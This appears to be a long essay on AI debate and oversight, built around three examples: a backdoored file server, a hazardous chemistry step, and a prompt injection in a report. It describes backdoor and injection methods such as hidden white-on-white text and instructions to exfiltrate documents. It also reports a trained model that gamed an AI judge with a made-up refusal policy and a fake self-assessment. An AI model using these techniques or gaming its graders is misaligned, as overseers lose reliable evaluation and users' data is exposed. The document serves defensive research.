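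Ordinary bugs can be as dangerous as backdoors. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's researchers found a flaw in macOS that could have let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the computer. The flaw needed a patch whether or not anyone had planted it.

Intent is also much harder to establish. The same twelve lines could come from a saboteur or a careless programmer, and running them won't show which. If the judge required proof of intent, a saboteur could avoid the penalty by making each backdoor look like a plausible mistake. If the defender instead loses reward for any harmful section, disguising a backdoor this way doesn't help it.

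Intent does matter after the verdict. If the company suspects sabotage, it should re-examine everything else the same model wrote and stop relying on that model for sensitive work. That investigation could take weeks, but the company can decide to keep the program off the server before it is finished.

The judge may still need to know what the company wanted. The defender could say that the company requested an emergency account, and the company may have no record of this. One solution is to require the defender to submit the program with a list of every way into the server. An emergency account on the list can then be inspected from the start, and any way in that the list omits counts against the defender.

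### How a slow login exposed XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. In early 2024, two releases contained a backdoor that affected SSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. In a message to a public security mailing list, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) explained how he had found it.

Reviewers could have read all the source code in the project's public repository without learning how the backdoor got into the finished library. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that most of the malicious code was in a pair of compressed files disguised as test files. The line that triggered it was missing from the repository and appeared only in the release files, which Linux distributions download to build their own packages.

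Freund, a software engineer who wrote that he was not a security researcher, had noticed over several weeks that SSH logins were using a lot of processor time. A tool that checks how programs use memory was also reporting errors. He timed login attempts under a user name that didn't exist. They failed after 0.299 seconds without the compromised library and 0.807 seconds with it.

The backdoor stayed inactive in certain conditions, apparently to make it harder to analyse. This let Freund repeatedly compare how the SSH server program ran with and without the backdoor active. On one of his older computers, the program took about half a second to start with the backdoor active, but only about 0.01 seconds after he changed one setting. He then recorded the program's execution both ways and looked for the point where the two records diverged.

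The timings alone would not have convinced a careful judge, because many harmless faults slow a program down. The person who added the malicious files could also offer innocent explanations. When the first version caused errors and crashes, the next release included supposed fixes, which that person discussed on several mailing lists.

A critic could have fitted better evidence on one screen. It could have shown the line in the release file beside the repository's version of that file, which lacked it. It could have added the hidden script that this line extracted from a test file, and pointed out that no test in the first compromised release used that file. Finally, it could have shown Freund's record of a login, in which the SSH server called code in the compression library instead of a standard function for checking the user's key. A judge doesn't need to understand the whole backdoor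 to see that a compression library shouldn't handle that check.

Freund could not offer a trigger because he had not yet worked out what input the hidden code would accept. He knew only that it probably gave an attacker some form of access. Later analysis showed that it ran only commands signed with a secret key, so only the attacker could have demonstrated a break-in on an affected computer. Researchers got around this by putting their own key into a copy of the backdoor, which let them run commands through it. A critic that can't activate a backdoor could ask the judge to allow the same kind of substitution.

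Freund urged people to upgrade as soon as possible. He could not say for certain who was responsible, but he thought the person who added the files was either directly involved or, less likely, had had their own system severely compromised. Few distributions had adopted the affected releases by then, and mostly in pre-release versions. Freund would have had nothing to investigate if the backdoor had caused no delay or errors.

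### When the code shown is not the code that runs

In the XZ case, an accurate excerpt from the repository could have misled a judge, because the release files differed from it. A debate about a program has to cover everything used to build it, including build instructions and test files.

Even an exact excerpt from the right file can look different from what the computer reads. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, includes invisible characters that control text direction, because Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes Trojan Source, an attack that Boucher and Anderson documented earlier. It uses these characters to make code appear on screen in a different order from the one the compiler reads. Most compilers accept the characters inside comments and strings. A person who approves an AI agent's command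 could therefore approve a different command from the one on the screen.

Comparing an excerpt with the program character by character won't catch invisible characters that change the order in which code is displayed, because both contain them. The software that displays excerpts should show characters in their stored order and mark the invisible ones. These have legitimate uses in Arabic or Hebrew text, but the defender should have to explain any that appear in login code. How the code looks doesn't affect what happens when it runs, which is another reason to prefer running it.

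A compiler can also insert a backdoor. In 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that added a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program, and added the same behaviour to new copies of itself. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) explains that an attacker could then delete every trace from the source code, and the backdoor would persist each time somebody rebuilt the compiler. No excerpt from the source code of the compiler or the login program would reveal it.

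*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) presents a way to detect this. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was built from its own source code, the check works like this:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler.
2. Use the compiler this produces to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

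The first step isn't enough because two compilers usually translate the same source code into different machine instructions, even when neither has a backdoor. But the compiler produced in the first step should still behave as the source code specifies, so using it in the second step should recreate the suspect compiler exactly. If the two files match, the source code accurately represents the suspect compiler. The check requires a build process that always produces the same file from the same source, and a second compiler without the same hidden behaviour.

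For the file server, the company could build the program from the stored source on two separately maintained computers and compare the fingerprints of the two resulting files. The technician should then test the exact file the company plans to install.

### Constants that nobody can judge by reading

Sometimes the judge can see all the relevant code and still be unable to tell whether it is dangerous. For example, Dual_EC_DRBG is a method for generating random numbers that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included in a 2006 standard. Encryption relies on random numbers because an attacker who can predict the numbers it uses may be able to work out secret keys.

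The method uses two constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure whose points can be added together. There is always some number e for which

P = eQ,

meaning that adding e copies of Q gives P. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate e from P and Q, but whoever chose the points could have started with e. Anyone who knows it can use a short stretch of the generator's output to work out its internal state, and then predict the numbers that follow.

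Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. They replaced an official constant with one whose secret number they knew, and could then recover the generator's state from 32 bytes of output. This proved that the design allowed a backdoor, but not that anyone held the secret number for the official constants. In 2013, press reports on documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened suspicions about the US National Security Agency. NIST then advised against using the method and later withdrew it.

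The official constants are disastrous if somebody knows e and safe otherwise, but the program is identical either way and its output looks random. A critic therefore has no trigger to show and can only demand that the defender justify how it chose the constants.

A good justification is a public procedure for generating the constant, which the judge can have somebody repeat. For example, the defender could put a simple published phrase through a hash function and derive the constant from the result. The defender would then have no practical way to choose a constant whose secret number it already knew. If the defender can't explain a constant, the judge should rule against it even if nobody has proved any harm, because replacing the constant is usually easy and using it could expose everything the program encrypts.

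This puts the burden of proof on the defender, so the rule has to stay narrow. A 40,000-line program may contain hundreds of ordinary constants, such as time limits and screen sizes, and a critic that could demand a justification for each one would overwhelm the judge. The rule makes sense for constants that the program's security depends on, which can also change unnoticed. In 2015, Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewall software, and researchers discovered that somebody had replaced the Q in its version of Dual_EC_DRBG. A reviewer would have seen one long, random-looking number replace another.

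### Proof instead of search

A machine-checked proof can give the judge direct evidence about every possible input, so nobody has to search for a trigger and the judge doesn't have to rely on a critic's failure to find harm.

Somebody first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. For the file server, part of it might be:

For every user name, password and file, the server opens the file only if the password is correct for that user name and the account has permission to open the file.

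The backdoor makes this statement false, so a defender that planted it has no valid proof to submit. The critic doesn't have to find the twelve lines. The judge has to understand the statement, but not the program or the proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense in a proof, because a small checking program will reject it.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that formal proofs about software used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most programs. In a project with the company Theorem that took a few weeks, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code.

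The researchers started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to find crashes. They turned each test into a claim about all inputs, and Claude wrote a proof for the proof checker Rocq to verify. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each claim is that the test program finishes normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

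РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report on the project, says the proofs total about 180 million lines, and a typical one is 600,000 lines long. The work also exposed bugs that testing had missed for years. One of them, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory.

The proofs apply to the compiled programs, so they also deal with part of the problem of untrustworthy compilers. If a compiler had introduced a memory error, the proof would have failed.

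### What a proof leaves out

A proof of this kind could succeed on the file server despite its backdoor, because letting an intruder in doesn't crash the server. EconoTimes notes that the guarantee doesn't rule out other bugs in the libraries. It also covers only programs that do one thing at a time, whereas a real file server handles many users at once, and it relies on a simplified model of Linux on one type of processor.

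To rule out the backdoor, somebody has to specify who may open which files. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that writing specifications is harder for software than for mathematics, whose rules are centuries old. Even verified applications may behave in ways their designers never anticipated. A proof that a program follows the Dual_EC_DRBG standard exactly would not protect against somebody who knows the secret number.

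A proof also depends on things outside it. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports development of the Ethereum blockchain, lists what people still have to trust in one of its verification projects. The list includes the formal description of the processor, the tools that translate code into the proof language, and the statements and assumptions of the theorems.

Anthropic and its collaborators built FlashProve, a system for proving which AI model produced a reply. It exists as a paper, a formal description and working code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team doesn't promise that all three match, so somebody has to read the formal statements to check.

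Proof checkers can have bugs too. Lean has had some, but Hindustan Times explains that programmers have written its core in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

Debate can help check the assumptions behind a proof. The critic can look for something the specification allows that the company would not want. In the file server's specification, the critic might point to the phrase "the account has permission" and name a former employee whose account nobody closed. That person can still log in and copy files, even though the proof is valid.

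## Dangerous steps in plans the judge lacks the expertise to assess

A technician can test an accusation against the file server by entering a user name on an isolated computer, but following the adhesive plan to see whether it produces a toxic gas would be unsafe. The judge, who knows no chemistry, therefore has to decide from the text whether one of the plan's 200 steps is dangerous. The critic can help by breaking its accusation into small claims, so that the judge needs expertise for as few of them as possible.

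### What the critic adds to step 137

Suppose the dangerous step reads:

*Step 137. Empty rinse bottle C into waste drum 2, then return the bottle to the shelf.*

The step uses only familiar words and looks like tidying up. It is dangerous because of what the two containers hold, which the plan gives elsewhere. In step 41 the technician filled bottle C with a sodium hypochlorite solution for cleaning glassware, and in step 112 they poured an acid into drum 2. Sodium hypochlorite is the active ingredient in household bleach. Bleach gives off chlorine gas when mixed with an acid, according to the Washington State Department of Health's *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners*.

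Mixing bleach with ammonia or an acid is one of the best-known chemical hazards, yet many people don't know about it. Gharpure, Hunter and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge and Practices Regarding Safe Household Cleaning and Disinfection for COVID-19 Prevention*, asked 502 US adults which statements about cleaning products they had heard were true. Only 58% picked the warning against mixing bleach with ammonia, and only 35% picked the warning against mixing it with vinegar, which is an acid. Yet 82% agreed at least somewhat that they knew how to clean their homes safely. The respondents came from an opt-in internet panel, so the exact figures may not hold for the whole population.

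The plan's wording can make the hazard harder to spot. It might list the acid as a rust remover, or the bleach only by its chemical name. Bleach in a laboratory plan isn't suspicious in itself, since biology labs commonly use a 10% solution as a disinfectant (Caltech, *Using Bleach in Biology Labs*).

The critic's accusation might consist of these claims:

| Claim | How to check it | Can a layperson do this? |
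|---|---|---|
| Step 137 puts the contents of bottle C into drum 2 | Read the step | Yes |
| Bottle C holds sodium hypochlorite and drum 2 holds an acid | Read steps 41 and 112 | Yes, unless a step in between changes the contents |
| The two give off chlorine when mixed | Look them up in a safety reference | Yes |
| Chlorine is dangerous at 10 parts per million | Look up the official limit | Yes |
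| The step releases enough chlorine to reach that level near the technician | Work it out from the amounts, the strengths and the ventilation | No |

The limit comes from CDC's *Chlorine* (1994), which lists 10 parts per million as immediately dangerous to life or health. The recommended ceiling for workers is 0.5 parts per million over 15 minutes. The danger level used to be 30 parts per million, so a defender could quote an older reference accurately and still mislead the judge, and the critic would have to point out its date.

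A competent defender would contest the last claim. In a closed room of 50 cubic metres, 10 parts per million amounts to half a litre of gas, but the judge can't tell whether step 137 would release that much. The defender might add that the technician works under a fume hood, which draws gases away. If step 136 moves the drum out of the hood, the critic can point to that step, and the judge can check it by reading the plan.

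The critic can also rely on a rule that applies regardless of the amount. The University of Utah's *Sodium Hypochlorite (Bleach) Incompatibility* tells laboratory staff to check the safety data sheet of any other chemical present before using bleach, and never to add bleach to an unknown solution. A layperson can see whether a plan breaks such a rule without working out how bad the result would be.

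### Reasoning with words the judge doesn't know

Irving and colleagues argued in 2018 that a judge can check an inference without understanding every word in it, which is the point of their Lemma 23.8 example. The critic could put its case against step 137 in the same form:

1. Any hypochlorite gives off chlorine when mixed with an acid.
2. Bottle C holds a hypochlorite.
3. Drum 2 holds an acid.
4. Therefore, emptying bottle C into drum 2 gives off chlorine.

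A judge who doesn't know what a hypochlorite is can still follow this argument, but its form doesn't show that the first three statements are true. For example, if step 120 neutralised the acid, drum 2 no longer holds an acid at step 137, even though it did at step 112. The judge would probably miss this, so the debate depends on the defender pointing it out.

A dishonest debater can also use unfamiliar words to hide problems from the judge. In the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues, needless jargon was estimated to move verdicts 7.2 percentage points towards the side that used it, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that jargon has an effect by itself. Requiring debaters to define each technical term in plain words would take little effort, and the opponent could challenge a false definition.

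Irving and colleagues also suspect that people would make more mistakes if they judged a long chain of statements a few at a time. They imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at once. In theory the judge can still decide who won, just as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the score at the end.

Their deeper doubt concerns complex concepts that nobody can reduce to an exact rule. A judge can check that a debater has applied an exact rule correctly, but people constantly reason with concepts that have none, such as "adequate ventilation" in the adhesive plan. An experienced chemist might look at the corner where the drum stands and know that the air there hardly moves, without being able to explain how they know. The critic may be right about this but have no chain of small claims to offer the judge.

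Irving and colleagues raise the problem that some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence, while a debate follows a single line of argument. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater making it has overstated their confidence. They also warn that other conclusions may depend on a method of reasoning the judge has never encountered. The debater would first have to convince the judge that the method is sound, which might be impossible.

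### Non-programmers judging code debates

Researchers at New York University tried to test debate across a wide gap in expertise. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which five people with no programming experience judged questions about code. Each judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to choose the correct output. They could question the AI debaters and use a search engine.

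Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies, with every judge doing two of each. The consultant argued for an answer chosen at random.

| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Questions | Easier | Harder |
| Correct verdicts in debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts in consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average searches per debate | 1.6 | 1.9 |
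| Average searches per consultancy | 2.3 | 0.8 |

The judges did worse with an opponent present, but ten sessions are too few to show that adding the opponent caused this. Eight correct verdicts out of ten are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The sessions in each pilot also reused the same four questions, and both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned the same function.

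The experiment was supposed to represent an AI that can exploit a person's ignorance, so a dishonest consultant should have fooled the judges often. The judges' high accuracy in consultancy showed that the models were poor liars, which made the setting invalid as a test of debate. The author therefore did not regard the pilots as "a negative result for debate". GPT-4 Turbo defended one wrong answer by appealing to the "metaphorical" meaning of the code, and in the second pilot a consultant claimed that 14 is less than 5. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone. The honest debaters also made mistakes on harder questions.

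The published confidence figures support the author's view. They imply that the consultant was dishonest in five consultancies in the first pilot and only two in the second, and that none of the seven fooled a judge. In the second pilot, judges' average confidence in the right answer was 87.5% when the consultant argued against it and 65.6% when the consultant argued for it.

Some judges also needed less help than the researchers had intended. One worked through the function by hand and reached the answer alone. A judge couldn't do the same with a plan for a new adhesive, because nobody can work out from the text alone how two chemicals react.

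On average, the judges used the search engine to visit fewer than one site per session. Several searched for a variable's name, which could not help them because the programmer had made it up. This discouraged the author, because a skilled liar could invent perfectly consistent but false rules for a programming language, and only an outside source would expose them. A reader of the post suggested asking both AIs what to search for. In a debate about the adhesive plan, the critic could go further and cite the line in a reference that supports its claim.

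A judge who consults an accurate reference can still choose the wrong answer. The function behind the first pilot's two errors resembles a base conversion, but it subtracts where a real conversion would divide. For the number 8 and base 3, it returns 222. The wrong answer on offer was 22, which is 8 correctly written in base 3, so a judge who looked up base 3 would have found support for the wrong answer.

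### Lay judges in medicine and science

Later studies used more convincing advisers than the New York University pilots, including when the advisers argued for wrong answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used AI advisers that cited sources, and found that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by about seven percentage points, while advice from a lone consultant did not improve it. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge ended with the right answer only 49% of the time.

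Without an opponent to object, medical advice can mislead people just as easily. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had physicians grade answers from a now-outdated AI model, then had laypeople rate some of these answers alongside answers from doctors. The laypeople rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the advice. They guessed correctly only about half the time whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer.

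Using several lay judges may help. Groups that voted after reading a debate improved from 43.1% to 62.5% in the experiments on scientific discoveries in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised this to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate before giving a final answer added nothing. Voting cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but it can't supply a fact that none of the judges knows.

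*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge from the same model family as the system it grades may miss the same medical errors, because both learned from similar data. Similarly, if the defender, critic and judge in a debate all lack the chemistry knowledge needed to recognize a dangerous step, the judge could approve the plan.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 articles and reports agreement scores of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement. On complex reasoning, disagreement among experts limited agreement. This is another reason to reduce an accusation to narrow questions, such as whether a named pair of chemicals reacts.

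### Experts overlook hazards too

Even an expert judge may miss a dangerous step. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Patient safety in the ‘Room of Horrors’ simulation*, gave 90 nursing students and nurses ten minutes each to inspect a mock hospital room with 11 planted hazards. Six were immediately visible, such as an unlocked bed. To notice the other five, participants had to combine two facts. For example, the patient was still receiving acetaminophen although a blood test suggested liver trouble.

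The experienced nurses, who had worked for one to five years, found an average of 3.2 of the six obvious hazards but only 1.3 of the five that required two facts. Students averaged 2.1 and 1.0, and nurses in their first year averaged 2.5 and 0.8. Experience helped, but even the experienced nurses missed about three-quarters of the harder hazards.

Step 137 is the harder kind of hazard because it is dangerous only in combination with steps 41 and 112. A chemist who saw step 137 alone would be no better than a layperson at spotting the danger, so the critic has to show the expert all three steps together. The nurses had to search the room and connect the facts themselves, so their scores don't measure how many would have recognised a hazard if shown both facts. That rate, the first of the two recognition rates, should be higher.

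Job titles and years of service are unreliable guides to who should judge, so expert judges need the same audit as lay ones. *An Investigation on the Influence of Operation Experience on Virtual Hazard Perception* reports that safety experts recognised electrical hazards better than other workers, but that more years on the job did not necessarily make workers more accurate. *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers* reports that construction workers miss a large share of hazards even after safety training.

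An AI critic and a human expert may complement each other. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of students' statistical projects and finds that they identified largely different problems. The AI reviewers caught technical errors and invalid methods that people often overlooked, but were worse at interpreting results and at criticism that required subject knowledge. In the adhesive debate, an AI critic could trace what each container holds through 200 steps, and a chemist could then judge whether the mixture matters.

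### What each remedy needs

A company whose judge doesn't know enough chemistry has several ways to settle a dispute over step 137:

| Remedy | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside references | A trusted source that covers the case | New materials may have no entry, and a true entry may not apply |
| An expert for selected excerpts | A tested expert, the accused step and the steps it depends on | The expert sees only what the debaters select |
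| Simulation or a small trial | An accurate model, or a safe way to try the step | A small trial may not predict what happens at full size |
| Refusing steps the defender can't justify | A standard for what counts as a justification | It blocks sound plans that are hard to explain |

References take the least work, and they are enough to show that mixing bleach and acid gives off chlorine. As with excerpts, the debaters shouldn't supply the text themselves. The opponent should also have a chance to show that the entry doesn't apply, for instance because the acid is no longer in the drum.

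When no reference covers the case, debate can reduce the expert time needed to check a plan. A chemist who needed ten minutes per step would take more than 33 hours to check all 200 steps, but only half an hour to check three flagged by the critic. This helps only if the dangerous step is among those three, because the chemist doesn't check the other 197.

Trials are much less useful here than for code. A technician can restart the file server after a test, but the consequences of laboratory hazards are typically irreversible (*LABSHIELD*, 2026). A chemist could try a very small quantity with proper protection, but some dangers grow with the size of the batch. A full drum of a reacting mixture may boil over because it loses heat more slowly than a few millilitres would. A simulation hurts nobody, but the debaters would then dispute whether the model includes the right reactions, which a lay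 judge is no better placed to decide.

The judge also needs a way to say that the question is still open. Irving and colleagues propose rewarding a debater for admitting ignorance if it can show that the ignorance is justified. If the critic argues that nobody knows how two new compounds react, the defender can win by producing a reliable measurement. If the defender can't, the judge can pass the question to an expert. Irving and colleagues accept honest admissions of ignorance because a successful lie could be disastrous. They also warn that debate becomes useless if the winning move is always to claim that nothing can be known for certain.

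### The cost of refusing sound plans

Refusing every plan with an unexplained step would be safe but wasteful. Suppose a plan is sound and the defender has a 99% chance of justifying each step to the judge. If the chances are independent, the defender will justify all 200 steps only about 13% of the time, so the company would reject about 87% of its sound plans. If the defender had to justify only three accused steps, the company would reject about 3% of them. The critic could still raise that figure by picking the steps that are hardest to explain.

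The loss would fall most heavily on original work, because a handbook can support almost every step of a routine plan but not of a plan for a new material. A strict rule would therefore reject many of the plans where a company most needs an AI that knows more than its staff.

How strict to be depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that the plan is harmful, D the damage it would then do, and V the value the company loses by refusing a sound plan. Refusing is the better choice when

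pD > (1 − p)V, or equivalently p > V / (V + D).

If the damage would be 99 times the value, the company should refuse once the chance of harm exceeds 1%. If damage and value are equal, it should refuse only when harm is more likely than not.

Often the company can delay the plan instead of abandoning it. Irving and colleagues accept that systems that can explain their answers might be weaker than systems that can't, but argue that waiting for explainable systems would still bring most of the benefit if the delay is acceptable. Waiting a week for a chemist's opinion would do an adhesive company little harm, but the same delay could lead to deaths if the plan were for producing a medicine during an epidemic.

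For step 137, the company can tell the technician to use a separate waste drum for bottle C, which is better than refusing or waiting. If a second drum costs $50 and an injury would cost $500,000, the change is worth making whenever the chance of injury exceeds 0.01%, so the judge doesn't have to work out how much chlorine the original step would release. The critic should then examine the revised plan, because the contents of the new drum may react with something the technician adds in a later step.

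## Hidden instructions in long documents

Unlike the adhesive plan, which endangers the technician who follows it, the supplier's 300-page report endangers any company that lets an AI model read it. One sentence in the appendix is an instruction to send the user's other documents to an outside address. Almost anyone who read that sentence would see that something was wrong, so the judge needs little expertise. But the critic has to find the sentence and show it to the judge without causing the judge to follow it.

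### Why long documents suit the attacker

The appendix sentence is a prompt injection. It can work because an AI model receives both the user's request and the document as text, and can't reliably tell which parts are instructions.

Long documents are a good place to hide instructions because people skim them while the model reads all of the text. Length also weakens the defences against them. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) had AI models review research papers that contained an instruction to give a high score. It kept the paper and the instruction the same and varied only how much of the paper the model saw. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

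| Text the model saw | No defence | Paper marked off as data | Injected passage located and deleted | Model trained to resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 91% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 91% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 96% | 45% | 78% |

The extra text made little difference to an undefended model, but it badly weakened the two defences that had worked on the abstract. The researchers don't know why. The surrounding text may obscure the signs that a defence relies on, or the instruction's position may matter. In a test on code reviews, the attack succeeded 53% of the time when the instruction came first and 87% when it came last.

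Most of these experiments used a small, older model, but newer ones are vulnerable too. Averaged over four tasks, an instruction disguised as a message from someone in authority succeeded 61% of the time against GPT-5.6 and 98% of the time against Qwen3.5-9B. Without an attack, the models gave the result the attacker wanted 8% and 10% of the time, respectively.

### Instructions that the AI wrote itself

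An outsider wrote the sentence in the supplier's report, and a defender that argues the report is safe may simply have overlooked it. An AI model can also write an instruction into its own output for whoever reads it next.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned to manipulate a judge through text in its output, without being told to. The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to earn high scores from an AI judge. Late in training, it refused the user's request, wrote a marker suggesting that its answer had ended, and added a favourable assessment of the refusal. It also made up a policy that prohibited the request. The researchers found this strategy in all 100 outputs they inspected.

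The trick also worked on judges that were not used in training. On a creative writing test, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's answers to a baseline model's about 90% of the time. Two other models trained in the same way did worse on this test.

If an outsider wrote the hidden instruction, the company can delete it and question the supplier. If the AI wrote it, the company should re-examine the AI's other work. Searching the AI's sources usually shows who wrote it, because an instruction that the AI copied will also appear in a source. The critic should also check whether a source told the AI to write the instruction.

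### Comparing the visible page with the extracted text

Someone can hide an instruction from people by printing it in white on a white page, shrinking it until it looks like a line, placing it beyond the page's edge or covering it with a picture. Software that extracts the text for an AI model may still pick it up, so the critic can look for words that appear in the extracted text but not on the visible page.

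Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a tool that makes this comparison:

1. It extracts the document's text and picks out passages that resemble known hidden instructions.
2. It makes an image of the part of the page where each passage should appear.
3. It uses text recognition software to read the words in the image.
4. It reports any suspicious words that are missing from the image.

PhantomLint found the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents that contained one, most of them CVs and research papers. It raised no alarm on six documents whose instructions were visible. It raised three false alarms on 3,257 papers accepted by the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

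The perfect detection rate is probably too high. Murray found most of the 113 documents by searching the web for familiar phrases, and the tool looks for passages that resemble ten such phrases. It might miss an instruction in unfamiliar words.

The comparison requires the original file. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs* that many systems convert a PDF to plain text before checking it, which can discard the positions and fonts that show a passage was invisible. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of which contained hidden instructions. A detector that used both the text and the file's structure correctly classified 95.9% of a balanced test set, in which each PDF with a hidden instruction had a matching harmless version. They don't claim it would work as well on real documents.

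People running a debate about a document should therefore keep the original file and show the judge an image of the page beside the extracted text. This is the same precaution as revealing the invisible characters that can make code look misleading on screen.

### Looking for passages addressed to a machine

An instruction printed in ordinary type on page 271 would pass this comparison, so the critic also has to look for text that tells a machine what to do. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) notes that injected sentences often fit the surrounding text but conflict with what the user asked for. The critic should therefore compare each passage with the user's request as well as with the passages around it.

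Standard detectors do badly at finding hidden instructions in long documents. Liu, Jia and colleagues tested nine detectors. On computer-generated research papers, three flagged every clean paper, and two others missed every attack. Another, PIShield, raised no false alarms but missed 34% of the attacks on papers and 85% of those on emails. Splitting documents into smaller pieces reduced misses but increased false alarms.

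*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gets better results by tracing the AI's answer back to the parts of the document that most influenced it and keeping only a few short passages. A separate model then reads those passages, the user's request and the AI's answer, and applies explicit rules about what counts as an injection. If the model finds an injection, it quotes the instruction and gives its reasons.

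AgentWatcher was tested on six sets of long documents, with a small model doing the user's tasks. Without a defence, between 11% and 89% of attacks succeeded, depending on the documents and the attack. With AgentWatcher, 0% to 6% succeeded, and the model did its ordinary work almost as well as before. An older detector, DataSentinel, also stopped most attacks, but it cut the model's score on one ordinary task from 1.00 to 0.08. These attacks and models differ from those in *LongPIBench*, so the results don't show how well AgentWatcher would work there.

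*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds hidden instructions using only the document and the user's request. It relies on a modified version of DataSentinel, which gives a model a secret word and asks it to repeat the word while ignoring the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, something in the text has probably diverted it.

PromptLocate first splits the document wherever the meaning of neighbouring words shifts sharply. It then uses binary search to find the shortest opening stretch that an injection detector flags, and treats the last piece of that stretch as part of the injection. It removes this piece and repeats the search until the detector flags nothing more. It also looks for data that the attacker supplied for the instruction to act on, which tends to make the rest of the document less predictable to a small language model.

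In the original tests, the passages PromptLocate found matched the actual injected passages with scores of 0.93 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Jia and colleagues also mixed three malicious product reviews with seven genuine ones. PromptLocate wrongly flagged at most 1% of the genuine reviews and missed 2–4% of the malicious ones. When the same detector checked each review separately, it wrongly flagged 44–68% of the genuine reviews and missed 32–64% of the malicious ones.

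These texts were much shorter than a supplier's report. Two examples that Jia and colleagues timed had 76 and 356 words. The "located and deleted" column in the table above also used PromptLocate, and there the attack's success rate rose from 13% on abstracts to 45% on full papers. On 100 real papers, with an instruction disguised as a message from the conference's organisers, the success rate was 87%. These figures cover the whole process of detecting, locating and deleting the passage, so they don't measure how often PromptLocate located the right passage.

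Other methods trace injections through an AI agent's activity. *DriftNet* (2026) presents a model that reads the log of an agent's steps. Even in the hardest cases, where harmless steps separated the injection from the action it caused, the model identified the exact entry point 94.9% of the time. *PI-Hunter* (2026) describes a tool that tests agents for weaknesses. In one test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 83% of the malicious sources, compared with 26% for an existing method. A critic could use these methods if the company had already run an agent on the report, or was willing to run one in isolation.

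### The removal test

Once the critic suspects a passage, it can ask for a test: remove the passage and see whether an AI model still misbehaves. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure the effect of a passage X on an action A as

Δ(X) = log P(A | C) − log P(A | C without X),

where C is everything the model has read, including the user's request. Suppose a model asked to summarise the supplier's report has an 80% chance of trying to send the user's files. If removing the appendix sentence cuts this to 0.1%, then Δ is about 6.7. If removing the user's request cuts it only to 75%, Δ for the request is about 0.06. The action therefore depends far more on the sentence than on anything the user asked for.

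Before a model takes a risky action, CausalArmor compares how strongly the user's request and each passage support that action, and cleans any passage that supports it more than the request does. In tests on Gemini 3 Pro against attackers who adapted to the conversation, it cut the attackers' success rate from 88.9% to 3.7%. The share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%.

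Two other systems use similar reasoning. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes replaying a step without the suspicious passages to see whether the model proposes the same action. *AttriGuard* (2026) argues that an injection is defined by what it causes rather than how it is worded. It tests whether the user's request would still justify the action if the document could supply facts but not steer the model.

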